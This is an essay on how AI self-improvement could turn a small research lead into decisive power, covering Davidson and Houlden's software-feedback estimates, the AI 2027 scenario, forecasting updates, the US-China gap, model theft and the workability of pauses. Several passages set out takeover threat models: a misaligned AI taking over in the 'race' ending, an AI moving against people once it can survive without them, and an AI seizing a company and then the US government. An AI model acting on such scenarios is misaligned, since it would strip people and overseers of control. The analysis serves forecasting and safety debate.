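In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving its own software, with no additional chips. Such an explosion would be especially dangerous for a developer that had paused, because a rival can install new software in far less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much research labour. If *r* is above 1, this extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas if *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

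The size of the change also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2^*p* times as fast, and each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. At their central estimate of 0.3 for *p*, the results are:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
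| 0.4 | 37% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter |

Their best guess for *r* is 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. The best data they found came from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. Passing the threshold makes little difference at first but a large one in the long run.

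Most of the early speed would come from replacing human researchers with AIs. Davidson and Houlden imagined a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but their central estimate is that software would improve only eight times as fast, which is close to 900^0.3, or 7.7. The rest of the labour would be wasted on duplicate work or on waiting for experiments.

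Overall, they estimated a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A tenfold speed-up lasting a whole year is possible in their model but unlikely. They considered a shorter burst more likely, with a 40% chance of three years' progress in four months, which is nine times the usual pace. During that burst, a three-month lead would equal 27 months of progress at the usual pace.

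Davidson and Houlden put little faith in their exact numbers. They held computing power constant, which probably makes the estimates too low. But weaker AI may find many of the easy improvements before full automation, which would leave fewer to drive an explosion. Their model also lets extra labour substitute for missing experiments more easily than Davidson's earlier one did. If experiments were a strict enough bottleneck, the first burst of progress would fade quickly.

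*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises similar doubts about METR's finding on Anthropic. Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably contributed to the acceleration. He adds that the finding concerns only AI research. To become better than experts in every other field, AI may need data that it can't get by improving its own code. A company could then be years ahead in AI research but have a much smaller lead in running a factory or an army.

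### The choice in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates much of its own research and then finds evidence that its newest AI is misaligned. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only months behind. OpenBrain has to choose between using its lead to fix the problem and continuing with the AI it has.

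The story has two endings. In "race", OpenBrain continues, and the misaligned AI eventually takes over. In "slowdown", the company goes back to a system it can monitor more easily and builds safer successors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a misaligned AI might move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the company succeeds in aligning its AI, fewer than a hundred technology executives and American officials end up with most of the power.

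OpenBrain can slow down only because it has a lead. If DeepCent were a week behind, the same safety work would put OpenBrain second. If DeepCent had stolen the misaligned AI, it would face the same choice with even less time. A larger lead makes slowing down easier but also gives a few people more control over what happens afterwards.

When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its writers' single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the story, and they later revised that estimate to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers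 than stop using AI for programming.

METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the story did not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance.

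All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean a system so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without it. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli considers that too fast, and some of their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher in mid-2028. Even if the forecast is off by a year, there would be very little time to reach the kind of agreement they want.

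### Who is ahead now

The leading American companies are close together on public tests. In November, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored within nine points of each other on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. These scores cover only publicly tested models, and both companies have stronger ones they have not released. A company pulling ahead by using AI for its own research might show little sign of it at first.

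The gap between the United States and China is larger. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the best Chinese models about four months behind on an index of many benchmarks. It suggested that the real gap was wider, because a four-month gap would mean that China already had a model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the update considered unlikely.

The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also come from China. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led them on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It nearly tied with Claude Opus 5.5 in coding, which suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed models is small, though Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model. Open-weight models limit how far behind a developer with enough chips can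 fall. All such developers gained access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when Moonshot published its parameters.

China is much further behind in computing than in models. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 12% as a reasonable but uncertain guess for China's overall share of computing.

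This difference would matter most after a theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The thief would catch up at once. But under Davidson and Houlden's central estimates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would improve its software only about a quarter as fast, because it could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. If the leader made 30 months of progress in the next three months, the thief would make about seven and a half months of progress, so it would have to keep stealing to keep up.

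Another large American company could do much more with the same stolen model, since it would have the chips to use it. A lead in computing takes years to erase, much longer than a lead in ideas, which can disappear almost immediately. A developer or government with both would have the most durable lead.

### Turning a lead into power

A small delay becomes decisive when three conditions hold together: AI greatly speeds up research, the leader stays ahead despite theft and imitation, and the leader turns its better AI into power before anyone catches up.

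The last condition is that the leader can become dominant before its rivals catch up. If a leader is three months ahead but needs two years to build the factories and robots that would let it dominate, its rivals will have equally good AI long before it finishes. If its AI could disable its rivals' computers within a week, a three-month lead would be more than enough.

Better designs alone may not bring power quickly. Alexander imagines someone taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if every Roman helped, they would need centuries to develop the industries to build one. An AI that designs a better weapon or chip would face a similar but shorter delay, because someone still has to manufacture it.

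But a leader may not need to out-produce the rest of the world. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some illegal means, all made more effective by AI, and probably after the AI had taken control of the company. This could happen much faster than building an army, and it would also give the company the government's resources. Other developers might unite against the leader, but they would have to share their discoveries without letting it steal them.

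These conditions are most likely to occur together just when a delay would be most useful. A commenter on Davidson's model pointed out that some safety research requires AI that is already close to human level. If a careful developer stops for several months then to do that research, a more reckless one may go through a full intelligence explosion in the same months. The same delay might not have been decisive a year earlier, but the AI needed for the research did not exist yet.

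Christiano now thinks this point may be close. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, sees a possibility of AI taking over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. These views are consistent with his argument that weaker systems come first, but they remove much of the reassurance other people took from it.

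A pause doesn't put a careful developer at a disadvantage if everyone joins it. If all developers stop for six months, a company that was three months ahead is still three months ahead at the end, however fast the research would have gone. But a company that secretly continued at ten times the old pace would gain five years of progress on the rest. The faster AI can improve itself, the less cheating it takes to undermine a pause, so developers would need a way to check on each other before the acceleration begins.
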